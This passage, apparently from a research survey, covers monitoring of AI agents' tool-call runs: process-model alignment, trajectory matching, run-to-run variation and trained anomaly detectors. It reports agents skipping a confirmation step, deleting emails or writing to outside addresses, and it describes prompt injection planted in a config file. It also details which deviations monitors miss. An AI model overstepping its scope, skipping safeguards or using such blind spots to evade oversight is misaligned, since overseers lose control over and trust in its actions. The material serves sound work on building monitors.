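Synchronous moves cost nothing and the others usually cost 1 each. The optimal alignment is the one with the lowest total cost. This amounts to an edit distance with insertions and deletions only, measured to the nearest permitted sequence instead of to one fixed plan. Vitale, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction*, define the fitness of a run σ against a model N as

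F(σ, N) = 1 − δ(γ*) / δ(γ_w)

where γ* is the optimal alignment, γ_w is the worst one, and δ adds up the cost of the moves. In the worst alignment nothing matches, so every call in the run is a log move and every step on the model's shortest path is a model move.

### Aligning the invoice runs

Run A searches twice and lists the folder, both of which the model allows, so it aligns at no cost and its fitness is 1. Runs B and D use the expected four tools in order and also score 1. Run C aligns like this, with ≫ marking the point where the model stays still:

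| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run C | search_email | read_email | save_file | delete_email | send_email |
| Model | search_email | read_email | save_file | ≫ | send_email |
| Move | synchronous | synchronous | synchronous | log | synchronous |

The cost is 1. The worst alignment has five log moves and four model moves, so the fitness is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89.

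This comparison no longer raises a false alarm on Run A, and it detects the deletion without anyone having to anticipate one. Unlike a set of rules, a process model forbids anything it doesn't include. The disadvantage is that an agent would also score 0.89 if it looked up Dana's address in the contacts list before writing.

The score is a poor measure of how serious a departure is. The agent that skipped the reading scores 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, slightly worse than the one that deleted an email. A single bad call also counts for less in a longer run, as it does with normalised edit distance.

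Giving moves different costs helps with this. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, point out that some deviations in a business process may be harmless while others have a dramatic effect, so the cost of a move can depend on the activity. If a deletion costs 10, the fitness of Run C falls to 1 − 10/18 = 0.44. As with a qualitative distance, though, the overseer has to think of deletions in advance.

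Choosing a threshold is still hard. Vitale and colleagues plotted the fitness of normal traces from one of their business datasets and found that a high percentage scored below 0.75, which they attribute to noisy logs and poor models. Against a model like that, Run C's 0.89 would be higher than the scores of many normal traces.

Run B still gets a perfect score because the model includes only tool names. Process models can also cover data, time limits and who carries out a step, but conformance checking usually focuses on the order of activities, which Rehse and colleagues give as one reason why few organisations use it. *AgentLTL* includes tool-call arguments in its rules, which it writes in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. An overseer could use it to require that the recipient of every send_email call be in the company directory. Run B would break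 that rule and Run D would not, but a message to Dana's private address would also break it.

Rules about arguments can only test what somebody can specify exactly. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must classify an incident's severity. The software that runs the process can confirm that the classification is in the right format, but not that it is correct. Similarly, an agent that filed the wrong attachment could align perfectly with the invoice process.

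### The cost of finding the best alignment

A model with a loop allows infinitely many sequences, so a program can't compare the run with each of them. In Schwanen and van der Aalst's analysis, the search is PSPACE-complete for a broad class of models that includes the workflow models most common in process mining, and NP-complete for simpler models built by nesting sequences, choices, loops and parallel blocks. In both cases, the running time of every known algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the input.

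Parallel steps cause much of the difficulty. The invoice model has none, so only one token ever moves through it, and the running time for such models grows only polynomially. A monitor can therefore compute alignments for a single agent with a short procedure, but it may need approximations for several agents working at once. *FoldA* adds that an ordinary alignment puts parallel events into a single sequence, which can make independent events look as if one depended on the other.

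### Matching in agent test suites

Software for testing agents mostly uses a simpler method, in which the developer writes down the expected calls and the program reports whether the run matches. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) offers three versions, defined in its *Evaluation Criteria*. Exact matching, the default, requires the same calls in the same order with nothing added. In-order matching requires all the expected calls in the right order but allows others in between. Any-order matching requires only that all the expected calls occur. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* adds a subset mode, which fails a run that makes any call outside the expected list. By default, LangChain's software counts two calls as equal only if their arguments also match.

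The table compares these methods on the invoice runs, assuming that one of Run A's searches is the expected one. The overseer wants A and D to pass and B and C to fail.

| Method | A: extra search and folder listing | B: outside address | C: deletion | D: new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or subset, tool names only | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Exact or subset, with arguments | fail | fail | fail | fail |
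| In-order or any-order, tool names only | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| In-order or any-order, with arguments | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Alignment with the process model | pass | pass | fail | pass |

Each method also rejects other acceptable runs. Exact matching fails a run for any harmless extra call. In-order matching fails an agent that writes to Dana just before filing the invoice, even if the overseer doesn't mind which comes first. Any-order matching accepts that run, but fails an agent that finds the email by listing the inbox instead of searching it.

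Results from *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyse satellite images, illustrate how much exact matching rejects. GPT-4.1-mini used all the expected tools, in any order, in 69.7% of runs, but its calls matched the reference exactly in only 36.5%, so about a third of its runs used every expected tool and still failed the exact match. *EO-Gym* attributes the difference to exploratory or redundant steps. A developer may want to reduce these, but an overseer would mostly regard flags on them as false alarms. GPT-5.1 used all the expected tools in only 36.8% of runs, but that figure alone doesn't show whether it left out necessary steps or found other routes.

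Some suites report a partial score instead of a pass or fail. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* calculates precision, the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made. When calls are matched by tool name, Run A has a precision of 5/6 and Run C 4/5, and both have a recall of 1, so the scores barely distinguish the run with the deletion, Run C, from the harmless Run A. The graded exact match in *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for mapping agents, depends on how far the run follows the reference before first departing from it. Run A departs after one call and Run C after three, so the harmless run looks worse.

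*AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, combines in-order matching with a list of forbidden tools and a list of tools that the agent may use only once. If delete_email is forbidden, Run A passes and Run C fails. Run B also passes, because the check compares only tool names. LangChain lets developers change how each tool's arguments are compared, so a test could check an email's recipient and ignore its body. A test suite with both features would sort all four runs correctly, but only if the developer had foreseen both problems.

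### Conformance checks on language-model agents

In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) tested a payment system in which several agents hand work to one another. They ran each of 18 models five times on each of 1,000 tasks and compared the handovers with an expected sequence. Their score combines the share of expected handovers that occurred with the share of actual handovers that were expected. The expected payment sequence has ten handovers, including a return to an earlier agent so that the user can confirm. When a user wrote a direct request such as "Process my payment", some models took it as confirmation and skipped the return. These runs contained eight of the ten expected handovers and no others, so the shares were 80% and 100% and the combined score was 88.9%.

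Ten of the 18 models took this shortcut at least occasionally. Four of them had completed every payment run successfully according to the older measures, which checked the outcome and the handovers but not the order of the handovers. This is good evidence that outcome scores can hide a skipped safeguard, but many of these models took the shortcut rarely. GPT-4.1 averaged 99.96% on payments, and since each shortcut lowers a run's score by 11.1 percentage points, it took the shortcut in four or five of its 1,250 payment runs. The score also gives every handover the same weight. Huang and colleagues list heavier weights for security-critical handovers as future work.

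*AgentLTL* tested seven models on more complicated procedures, with up to 50 required calls. Each model did 360 runs per setting, using artificial arithmetic tools. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules a run follows. Without enforcement, the models' average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. Every model did worst on order. Checks on the overall sequence of calls passed between 11% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, while checks on arguments taken directly from the prompt passed between 74% and 100% of the time.

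Agents that broke the procedure often still gave the right answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the sequence checks but answered correctly in 94% of runs. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance but answered correctly in only 43%. Low compliance therefore doesn't reliably indicate a wrong answer, although in a clinic or a bank a skipped check can matter even when the answer is right.

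*AgentLTL* also tested responding to violations during the run. Blocking the offending call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, raised compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations. It was the worst of the three settings for four models because they lost the chance to recover.

Neither study reports a false alarm rate. In both, the reference defined what counted as a violation, so no violation could be a false alarm. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compared fitness with task success, which is independent of the model. They derived a simple process model from recorded runs in each of twelve public datasets, then tested whether fitness predicted failure in the nine that recorded outcomes. Fitness had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance. AUROC is the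 probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one.

The models were strict enough to reject at least 99.9% of runs whose calls the researchers had shuffled, on the eight datasets of real runs with recorded outcomes. When the researchers replaced, inserted or swapped a single call, the models rejected between 77% and 100% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset. But the models had been built from both failed and successful runs, and new runs of both kinds fitted them almost perfectly. An agent that fails usually makes a familiar sequence of calls. A model that an overseer wrote to describe only correct procedure might detect more failures, though it would still miss those in the calls' arguments or the agent's reasoning.

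### Who writes the process model?

Rehse and colleagues say conformance checking also remains uncommon because process models are lacking, even in organisations with established procedures. *AgentLTL* generated its rules automatically from known correct runs, but says that in real use experts in the field would have to write them. It did not study how well experts would write the rules or how their mistakes would affect the scores. Commercial products have the same gap. SAP sells a tool that checks whether agents stay within the boundaries "defined by the organization", so the customer has to define them.

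A language model can write a first draft of the permitted process from existing text. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, extract rules from the agent's prompts and instructions and check its runs against them. On 424 customer-service runs, their tool found violations that outcome scores had missed. *Checking Medical Process Conformance by Exploiting LLMs* does something similar with clinical guidelines, which normally exist only as text. This approach covers only what somebody has written down, and agents overstep their scope more often when nobody has stated it explicitly.

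The drafts can also be wrong. *MANTRA* (2026), which builds compliance tests from procedure documents, has a language model write the checks and, independently, a formal model of the procedure. Comparing the two can reveal an error in one of them, but not a misreading that affects both, which an ambiguous document might cause.

Many tasks people give agents have no settled procedure. Even where one exists, the right next step can depend on what the agent finds, and *AgentLTL* acknowledges that its rules, fixed before the run, can't adapt when an empty result makes a later step pointless. Program repair is even less constrained, because the agent may read any file, run any test and go back as often as it needs to. A narrow process model would flag most good repairs, while one that allowed any tool in any order, which process miners call a "flower model", would give every run a fitness of 1.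 Cho and colleagues found that standard methods for deriving a process model from a log tended to produce something close to a flower model when applied to agents.

One compromise is to describe the work more coarsely. *AgentLens* (2026) sorts a programming agent's steps into stages such as exploring, implementing and verifying. Nearly two-thirds of its score depends on whether the run moves forward through the stages and spends its time on them in a typical pattern. This allows for many different repairs, but a deletion during the implementing stage would probably look like any other edit. Another compromise is to derive the structure from past normal runs, as TraceAegis does. An overseer can also write only prohibitions that apply to any task, such as never deleting an original or never writing to an outside address, instead of describing the procedure.

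## How much do an agent's actions vary when nothing is wrong?

An agent that handles the same invoice ten times, starting from the same mailbox, will probably not make the same tool calls each time. If all ten runs are acceptable, the distances between them indicate how much runs can differ when nothing is wrong. A monitor with a threshold within that range will flag some acceptable runs. A useful threshold therefore has to be above the range, which means the monitor will miss bad runs that score within it.

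### Why repeated runs differ

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input produces the same output.

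Even if a model always picks the most probable token, its output can vary between runs with the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how the hardware divides up the work and which other requests it is processing at the time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of programming agents built on the open models Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2. With DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0, two runs of the same task had typically diverged by the fifth token. At temperature 0, they had typically diverged by the 56th, which is still very early in a long run. In one of the two setups, the same model also solved fewer tasks at temperature 0 (20.4%) than at temperature 1.0 (31.4%).

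In one pair of runs, both at temperature 0, a small difference in phrasing grew into a difference in approach. The task was to add a method to a class called Paginator, and the first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

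### Ordinary runs of nineteen office tasks

Yagubyan measured this variation on 19 tasks involving contacts, email, calendars and similar tools. The tools were simulated and always gave the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Six models did each task ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

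For structure, Yagubyan used tool-sequence similarity, which is 1 minus the normalised edit distance between the tool names in two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs. The mean was 0.87. Argument consistency, the average overlap between the arguments at each step, was lower at 0.69. Subtracting from 1 gives the distance between two runs of the same task:

| Kind of task | Tool-sequence distance | Argument distance |
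|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Chains of several tools | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Finding data | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Computation | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| All tasks | 0.13 | 0.31 |

An agent can reasonably handle the ambiguous requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", in several ways. Two runs of the same request differ in structure by 0.21 on average, slightly more than the 0.20 for Run C, which deletes an email in the invoice example. On tasks like these, a threshold low enough to catch the deletion would probably flag many ordinary runs.

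However, one model accounts for much of the 0.21. Llama 3.3 70B had a similarity of only 0.54 on the ambiguous tasks, so the other five models must have averaged about 0.84, a distance of 0.16. The invoice task is also more clearly specified than the ambiguous tasks, and is probably more like the chained tasks, which had a distance of 0.10.

Even then, the average is a poor basis for setting the threshold. One extra call in a four-call task produces a distance of 0.20. If half the pairs of runs were identical and the other half differed by one harmless call, the average would be 0.10, and a threshold low enough to flag Run C would also flag half the pairs.

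Arguments are a bigger problem, because in every category the ordinary argument distance is larger than the 0.17 that Run B scores for writing to an outside address. Yagubyan acknowledges that part of this distance is structural variation, since an extra call disrupts the matching by position. But a wrong recipient changes only one value among many, and ordinary runs differ in more than one.

An overseer can reduce the normal variation in an agent's actions by giving clearer instructions. Ambiguous instructions made arguments considerably less consistent, while the differences between models were not statistically significant.

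### Is variation in arguments harmless?

Yagubyan also scored every run as correct or incorrect, and 77.1% were correct. When a model's tool sequences on a task were at least 0.90 similar, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Argument consistency did not correlate significantly with correctness (0.12), and Yagubyan concluded that variation in arguments is benign.

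The scoring was too loose to support that conclusion, because a run could go outside its scope and still count as correct. A run passed if the agent called the required tools, a few key arguments matched expected patterns, and the final answer contained what the user had asked for. In a task about telling Alice that a meeting had moved, the message had to go to Alice and mention 3pm, but the agent could have added somebody's salary and still passed. The rubric also had no general penalty for extra calls. For the request about tomorrow's meetings, any call that listed calendar events was enough, so some of the loosest checks applied to the kind of task where arguments varied most.

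Newer evidence contradicts even the narrower claim that argument variation doesn't predict failure. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B ten times on each of about 500 household, app and shopping tasks to test whether consistency separates the tasks an agent usually completes from those it usually fails. Yagubyan's argument measure separated them better than the tool-sequence measure, with an average AUROC of 0.729 compared with 0.674 (guessing gives 0.50).

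How much the arguments add depends on the tools. In the household tasks, 41% to 60% of the agents' steps used the command "go to", and only the argument shows where the agent went. In the app tasks, each model used around 200 differently named functions, and the names alone predicted success about as well as names and arguments together.

### Would checking the first two calls be enough?

When two of Yagubyan's runs differed, the first difference was in the first two calls 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore recommends a lightweight monitor that compares only those two calls with a reference run. But even the tasks classed as hard took an average of only three calls, so it isn't surprising that most first differences were in the first two.

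The first difference from the expected run may also be unimportant. In the invoice example, Run A first departs from the expected run at its second call, with a harmless extra search, while Runs B and C first depart at their fourth. A monitor that checked only the first two calls would flag A but miss B and C, the runs that matter, along with any other scope violation late in a run.

The first call is easier to compare because every run makes it in the same situation. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses agreement on the first action as a separate measure for this reason. Once two runs differ, the agent may be responding to different information in each, so comparing their third calls, for example, can be misleading.

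Ma and colleagues deal with this by comparing actions only where two runs have reached the same situation, even if they reached it at different steps. For each situation, they calculate the share of pairs of runs that took the same action. In one household task, putting a saltshaker on a cabinet, five of the ten runs started by looking around and the other five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs agreed and the score was 0.44. The early disagreement was just two ways of starting a search. All ten runs later reached a second countertop, acted identically from there on and succeeded. When averaged over whole runs, the score had an AUROC of 0.811, the highest of the measures they tested.

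### Variation as a sign of failure

If agents vary more when they are about to fail, variation could be a warning sign. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agent could search for documents, read one, or give an answer. Four models answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

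| Model | Correct answers | Distinct action sequences per ten runs | AUROC for detecting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 0.71 |

Depending on the model, answers were correct 82% to 87% of the time on questions with one or two distinct sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time on questions with four or more. Hard questions cause both variation and errors, which explains part of this gap. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, variation was still associated with errors for three models but not for Claude.

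An AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78 is clearly better than guessing, but for three of the four models the best predictor was how much the ten final answers disagreed, rather than a measure of the agents' actions. For Gemini, the best predictor was the number of action sequences. Agreement on the second action had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60, which is further evidence against relying on the first two calls.

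The alarms were also more reliable for some models than others. For Claude, the best threshold caught 63.6% of failures, but only 23.9% of its alarms were correct. Claude got 18.5% of the questions wrong, so flagging questions at random would have been nearly as precise. For Gemini, which got 27.8% of the questions wrong, 72.1% of alarms were correct.

Methods based on variation can't detect failures in which the agent makes the same mistake every time. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, a model took at most two different routes and usually gave the wrong answer. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors. An agent that oversteps its scope in the same way in every run would look equally consistent.

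A smaller test at temperature 0 used 20 questions with five runs each. Claude and Gemini repeated the same sequence of actions in every run of a question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama averaged 2.3. So temperature 0 can remove the variation in short tasks for some models, but it did not in Bjarnason and colleagues' long programming runs.

Mehta's own programming runs show how much differences in length alone can add to the edit distance. Claude was the steadiest of the four models on 50 repair tasks, averaging 53.3 steps with a standard deviation of 17.7% of the mean. Runs one standard deviation below and above that average have about 44 and 63 steps. Turning the shorter run into the longer one takes at least 19 insertions, so the normalised edit distance is at least 19/63 = 0.30, even if the runs otherwise match.

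### Recursive Semantic Divergence

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compare the meaning of two runs' actions, and try to predict how far the runs will diverge before they finish. A language model, GPT-4.1, looks at what the two runs did at the same step. It gives a disagreement d of 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. The divergence from a situation s is

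U(s) = the average, over pairs of runs starting from s, of d_0 + γd_1 + γ²d_2 + …

where d_0 is the disagreement at the next step, d_1 the one after that, and so on. The researchers set γ to 0.8, so each step counts for 20% less than the one before. Two agents that contradicted each other forever would approach a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The measure is recursive because the divergence at any point equals the disagreement there plus 0.8 times the divergence from the next point on.

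If the judgements of equivalence are right, a low value such as U(s) = 0.1 means that the next actions of two runs contradict each other at most 10% of the time, and that at least 80% of the agent's choices belong to one group of equivalent actions.

Calculating U(s) directly would take many runs from every situation. The researchers instead train a small neural network on pairs of past runs to estimate U(s) from the record so far. A monitor could then get a score at each step of a single run. The score is a forecast of how much the agent's next steps might vary, not a measure of how far its past steps departed from what the overseer expected.

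Order is still a problem when comparing meanings. In an example from the paper, one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another does the reverse. GPT-4.1 counts both steps as contradictions, so the total is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, although both runs end with the same bookings. By the same method, Run A in the invoice example would differ from the expected run at the second, third and fourth steps and score 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. Run C would differ only at the fourth step and score 0.51. The discount makes this worse by giving later steps less weight.

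The arguments of tool calls are also still hard to compare. Given 343 pairs of calls that used the same tool with different arguments, GPT-4.1 labelled 93.9% as contradictions. Many of those differences may have been real, and a manual check of 30 pairs of actions mostly agreed with its labels. Still, a reworded message to Dana could easily receive the same score of 1 as a message to an outsider.

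The researchers also used the estimate as a training reward, to make agents more consistent. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen-3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion, and tested each on two sets of simulated tool-using tasks. The main outcome was how much an agent's progress on a task varied between runs, relative to its average progress. This variation fell by between 2.6% and 50.5% in seven of the eight combinations of model and task set, and rose by 14.2% in the other. The Qwen-2.5 results come from at most eight tasks in each set.

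Abichandani and colleagues traced the increase to a task on which training for consistency had reinforced a failure. The trained agent failed more often, its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, and its results varied less in absolute terms.

For the larger Qwen-2.5 model, training cut divergence from 0.672 to 0.317 on one set of tasks but left it at about 0.87 on the other, which simulates airline customer service. Training of this kind therefore doesn't reliably reduce the divergence a monitor will find when nothing is wrong.

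### Do newer models vary less?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model did every task five times, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. Consistency improved little over the period, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

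They also found that agents chose the same types of action much more reliably than they repeated the order. A distance that ignores order would therefore have a lower floor than edit distance, but it would not detect when an agent carried out a safeguard too late.

Some of the newest models vary less, at least on short tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra did 50 desktop tasks five times each at its low reasoning setting, and fully solved 42 of them in all five runs. The agent sends its keyboard and mouse actions in batches, and on a typical task the longest and shortest runs differed by only one batch.

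The exceptions can be large, though. All five runs of one task, cleaning up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet, got full marks, using 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches. The longest run entered a formula row by row, while the shortest selected the whole column and entered the formula once. Comparing those two runs batch by batch gives an edit distance of at least 5/7 = 0.71, even though nothing went wrong in either.

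Longer programming tasks still produce varied results. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the standard deviation of a model's score across runs of the same task averaged 7.3 points on a 100-point scale for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures measure outcomes, but two runs that produce code of different quality must have involved different actions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable average over the whole benchmark because its variation on individual tasks cancelled out, so a stable overall score is no evidence of consistent behaviour on any one task.

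All these studies except the one on training repeat identical tasks, mainly to see how one agent varies. An overseer's log usually contains tasks that are similar but not identical, such as processing invoices from different suppliers. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can be consistent within a task and still lack a coherent strategy across tasks. A floor measured by repeating one task is therefore likely to be too low for a monitor that compares each new run with a log of similar tasks.

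## How well do trained detectors pick out abnormal runs?

A trained detector fits its measure to examples, whereas a plan distance uses a formula chosen in advance. The detector might therefore learn to ignore the harmless variation that makes a fixed threshold unreliable. Trajectory Guard, TraceAegis and TrajAD are three such detectors, published between October 2025 and February 2026.

All three papers report F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

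F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A monitor with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.80 has an F1 of 0.64/1.20 = 0.53. F1 depends on the share of runs that are abnormal, because precision does. A detector that flags every run scores 0.67 if half the runs in a test are abnormal, but 0.10 if only 5% are. F1 scores from tests with different mixes of runs therefore aren't comparable.

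### Trajectory Guard

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, set out to build a detector fast enough to check agents as they work. Advani trained it on normal runs from two public collections. One records steps as short commands, such as "Check roaming charges", and the other as structured tool calls. To make abnormal test runs, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal runs. In one phone company task, GPT-5 added a search for new apps and a check for tower maintenance.

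Advani first tried treating abnormal runs as outliers. An embedding model turned each step into a list of numbers, with similar lists for steps with similar meanings. Advani averaged the lists for all the steps in a run and applied three standard methods for finding outliers. The best had an F1 of 0.69. The other two had 0.55 and 0.53, below the 0.63 that flagging every run would have scored, since 836 of the 1,836 test runs were abnormal.

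Averaging fails for much the same reason that dividing an edit distance by length does. If a run has nine normal steps and one bad one, the bad step has only a tenth of the weight, so the average still looks like that of a normal run. Averaging also discards the order of the steps, as action-set distance does.

A second version learned to match runs to tasks, which raised F1 to about 0.82. It still ignored order, and it transferred badly between the two formats.

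The final version has two branches. One turns the task description into 128 numbers. The other reads the steps in order and updates a summary after each, which also ends up as 128 numbers. A further network, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the steps from that summary. Training minimises

L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild

The matching loss compares a task's distance from its own run with its distance from a run that belongs to another task:

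L_match = max(0, d(task, own run) − d(task, other run) + 1)

The matching loss reaches 0 once the other run is at least 1 unit farther away. The rebuilding loss, L_rebuild, is the average squared difference between the original steps and the rebuilt ones. Because the network trains only on normal runs, it should rebuild familiar sequences well and strange ones badly. The matching loss is meant to help detect runs that suit some other task, and the rebuilding loss is meant to help detect runs whose steps don't fit together. On validation data, F1 was 0.82 with the matching loss alone, 0.75 with the rebuilding loss alone, and 0.92 with both.

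Advani compared the result with four language models acting as judges:

| Detector | F1 on synthetic anomalies | Recall on RAS-Eval | Recall on Who&When | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 ms |

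Trajectory Guard's 0.92 combines 0.88 on the runs written as commands and 0.94 on the structured tool calls. It was about as accurate as the better judges and 17 to 27 times faster on a GPU. On a CPU it took 161 ms, about three and a half times faster than the quickest judge. All four judges are old or small models, so the comparison is a better guide to speed than to what a current judge would catch.

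The recall figures for the two outside datasets are weaker evidence than they look. RAS-Eval supplied 3,802 runs in which an attacker had interfered with the agent's tools, and Who&When supplied 184 logs of failures by teams of agents. Advani tested no normal runs from either source, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1.00 on both. Some alarms may also have occurred only because the runs differed from the training data. Advani could have tested for false alarms on RAS-Eval, which also includes normal runs. Zavrak (2026) used 605 of them in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*.

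The detector also does worse on longer runs. F1 was 0.96 on runs of two to five steps but 0.87 on runs of 11 or more. The summary holds 128 numbers however long the run is, so the decoder rebuilds long normal runs less accurately, and the detector wrongly flags some of them as abnormal. Many agents take far more than 11 steps, and Claude averaged 53 in Mehta's program-repair runs.

### TraceAegis

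Liu and colleagues built TraceAegis to learn from a log of normal runs. It divides a run into short units and checks each one, rather than compressing the run into a fixed number of values.

An algorithm finds the units by arranging the tools in levels. It first places each tool at the earliest position the tool occupies in any logged run, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent with all the runs. Tools on the same level can come in any order. The clinic agent first fetches a list of symptom keywords, then asks which departments suit the patient, then requests a checklist from each of those departments, so the departments share the third level. If a patient needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the run splits into two units that begin the same way and end in different departments.

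A language model then writes a rule for each kind of unit. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one logged run and arm pain did in another, the rule accepts either symptom. The system flags a new run if any of its units is missing from the log. Otherwise, a language model compares the run's details with the rules.

The researchers tested this on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they collected 1,300 normal runs and made 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unseen sequences, which came from tasks outside the agent's purpose (such as a search for sensitive files) or from malicious text in a tool's response. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. The clinic agent sent patients to the wrong department. The purchasing agent might send the equipment division a request for a supplier audit, which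 is a service.

The table gives the number of abnormal runs that TraceAegis found out of 150. The numbers in brackets are for the same language model judging runs without TraceAegis.

| Language model | Clinic, unseen sequence | Clinic, wrong content | Purchasing, unseen sequence | Purchasing, wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 143 (135) | 137 (93) | 150 (64) | 64 (40) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 142 (113) | 149 (120) | 150 (134) | 130 (13) |
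| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 140 (96) | 142 (79) | 150 (48) | 109 (69) |
| Qwen3-235B | 142 (120) | 148 (124) | 150 (140) | 129 (86) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 141 (120) | 148 (113) | 150 (143) | 130 (84) |

In purchasing, TraceAegis found every unseen sequence whichever model it used, which makes sense for a check that looks the sequence up in a log. Results varied much more for runs with wrong content in a familiar sequence, which are closer to Run B in the invoice example. TraceAegis found at least 137 of these runs in the clinic, but between 64 and 130 in purchasing, depending on the model.

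With GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3, the overall F1 was between 0.93 and 0.97, and the published figures imply false alarms on roughly 3% to 8% of normal test runs. Some of this success may come from differences in the number of calls per run. Normal clinic runs averaged 4.67 calls, runs with unseen sequences 3.41, and runs with wrong content 6.63. Purchasing runs showed the same pattern, so counting calls alone would have separated some abnormal runs from normal ones.

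The researchers also removed each part of the system in turn. Without the rules, F1 in the clinic fell from 0.95 to 0.89 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.97 to 0.91 with DeepSeek-V3. Without the levels, the rules were based on whole runs, and F1 fell to 0.50 and 0.76, lower than the same models scored without TraceAegis (0.87 and 0.85). One such rule mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, and one of its conditions left out the oncology visit.

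Another test used an agent that looks for security flaws in software at a technology company. The agent normally gathers context, prepares it, analyses the code, verifies its findings by running the code, and writes a report. The researchers planted instructions in a configuration file that the agent would fetch. In some runs, the instructions made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. In others, they replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis found 132 of the 140 abnormal paths, a recall of 94.3%. The paper calls this figure accuracy and gives no false alarm rate for the test. The 140 cases were variations on two attacks that the researchers had designed.

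In the invoice example, TraceAegis would flag Run C if no logged run had deleted an email. Run A would pass only if the log included a similar run with a folder listing. The result for Run B would depend on how the language model applied the rule about recipients. The model is instructed to treat two sets of conditions as matching if at least one pair of items is similar, and to tolerate extra items, so a message to both Dana and an outsider might pass.

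The quality of the log also matters a great deal. By design, new runs can add relations between tools but never remove any, so if somebody mistakenly logs a bad run as normal, the system will keep treating its sequence as familiar.

### TrajAD

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that judges whether a run is abnormal and identifies the first faulty step, so that the agent could go back to the point just before that step and try again.

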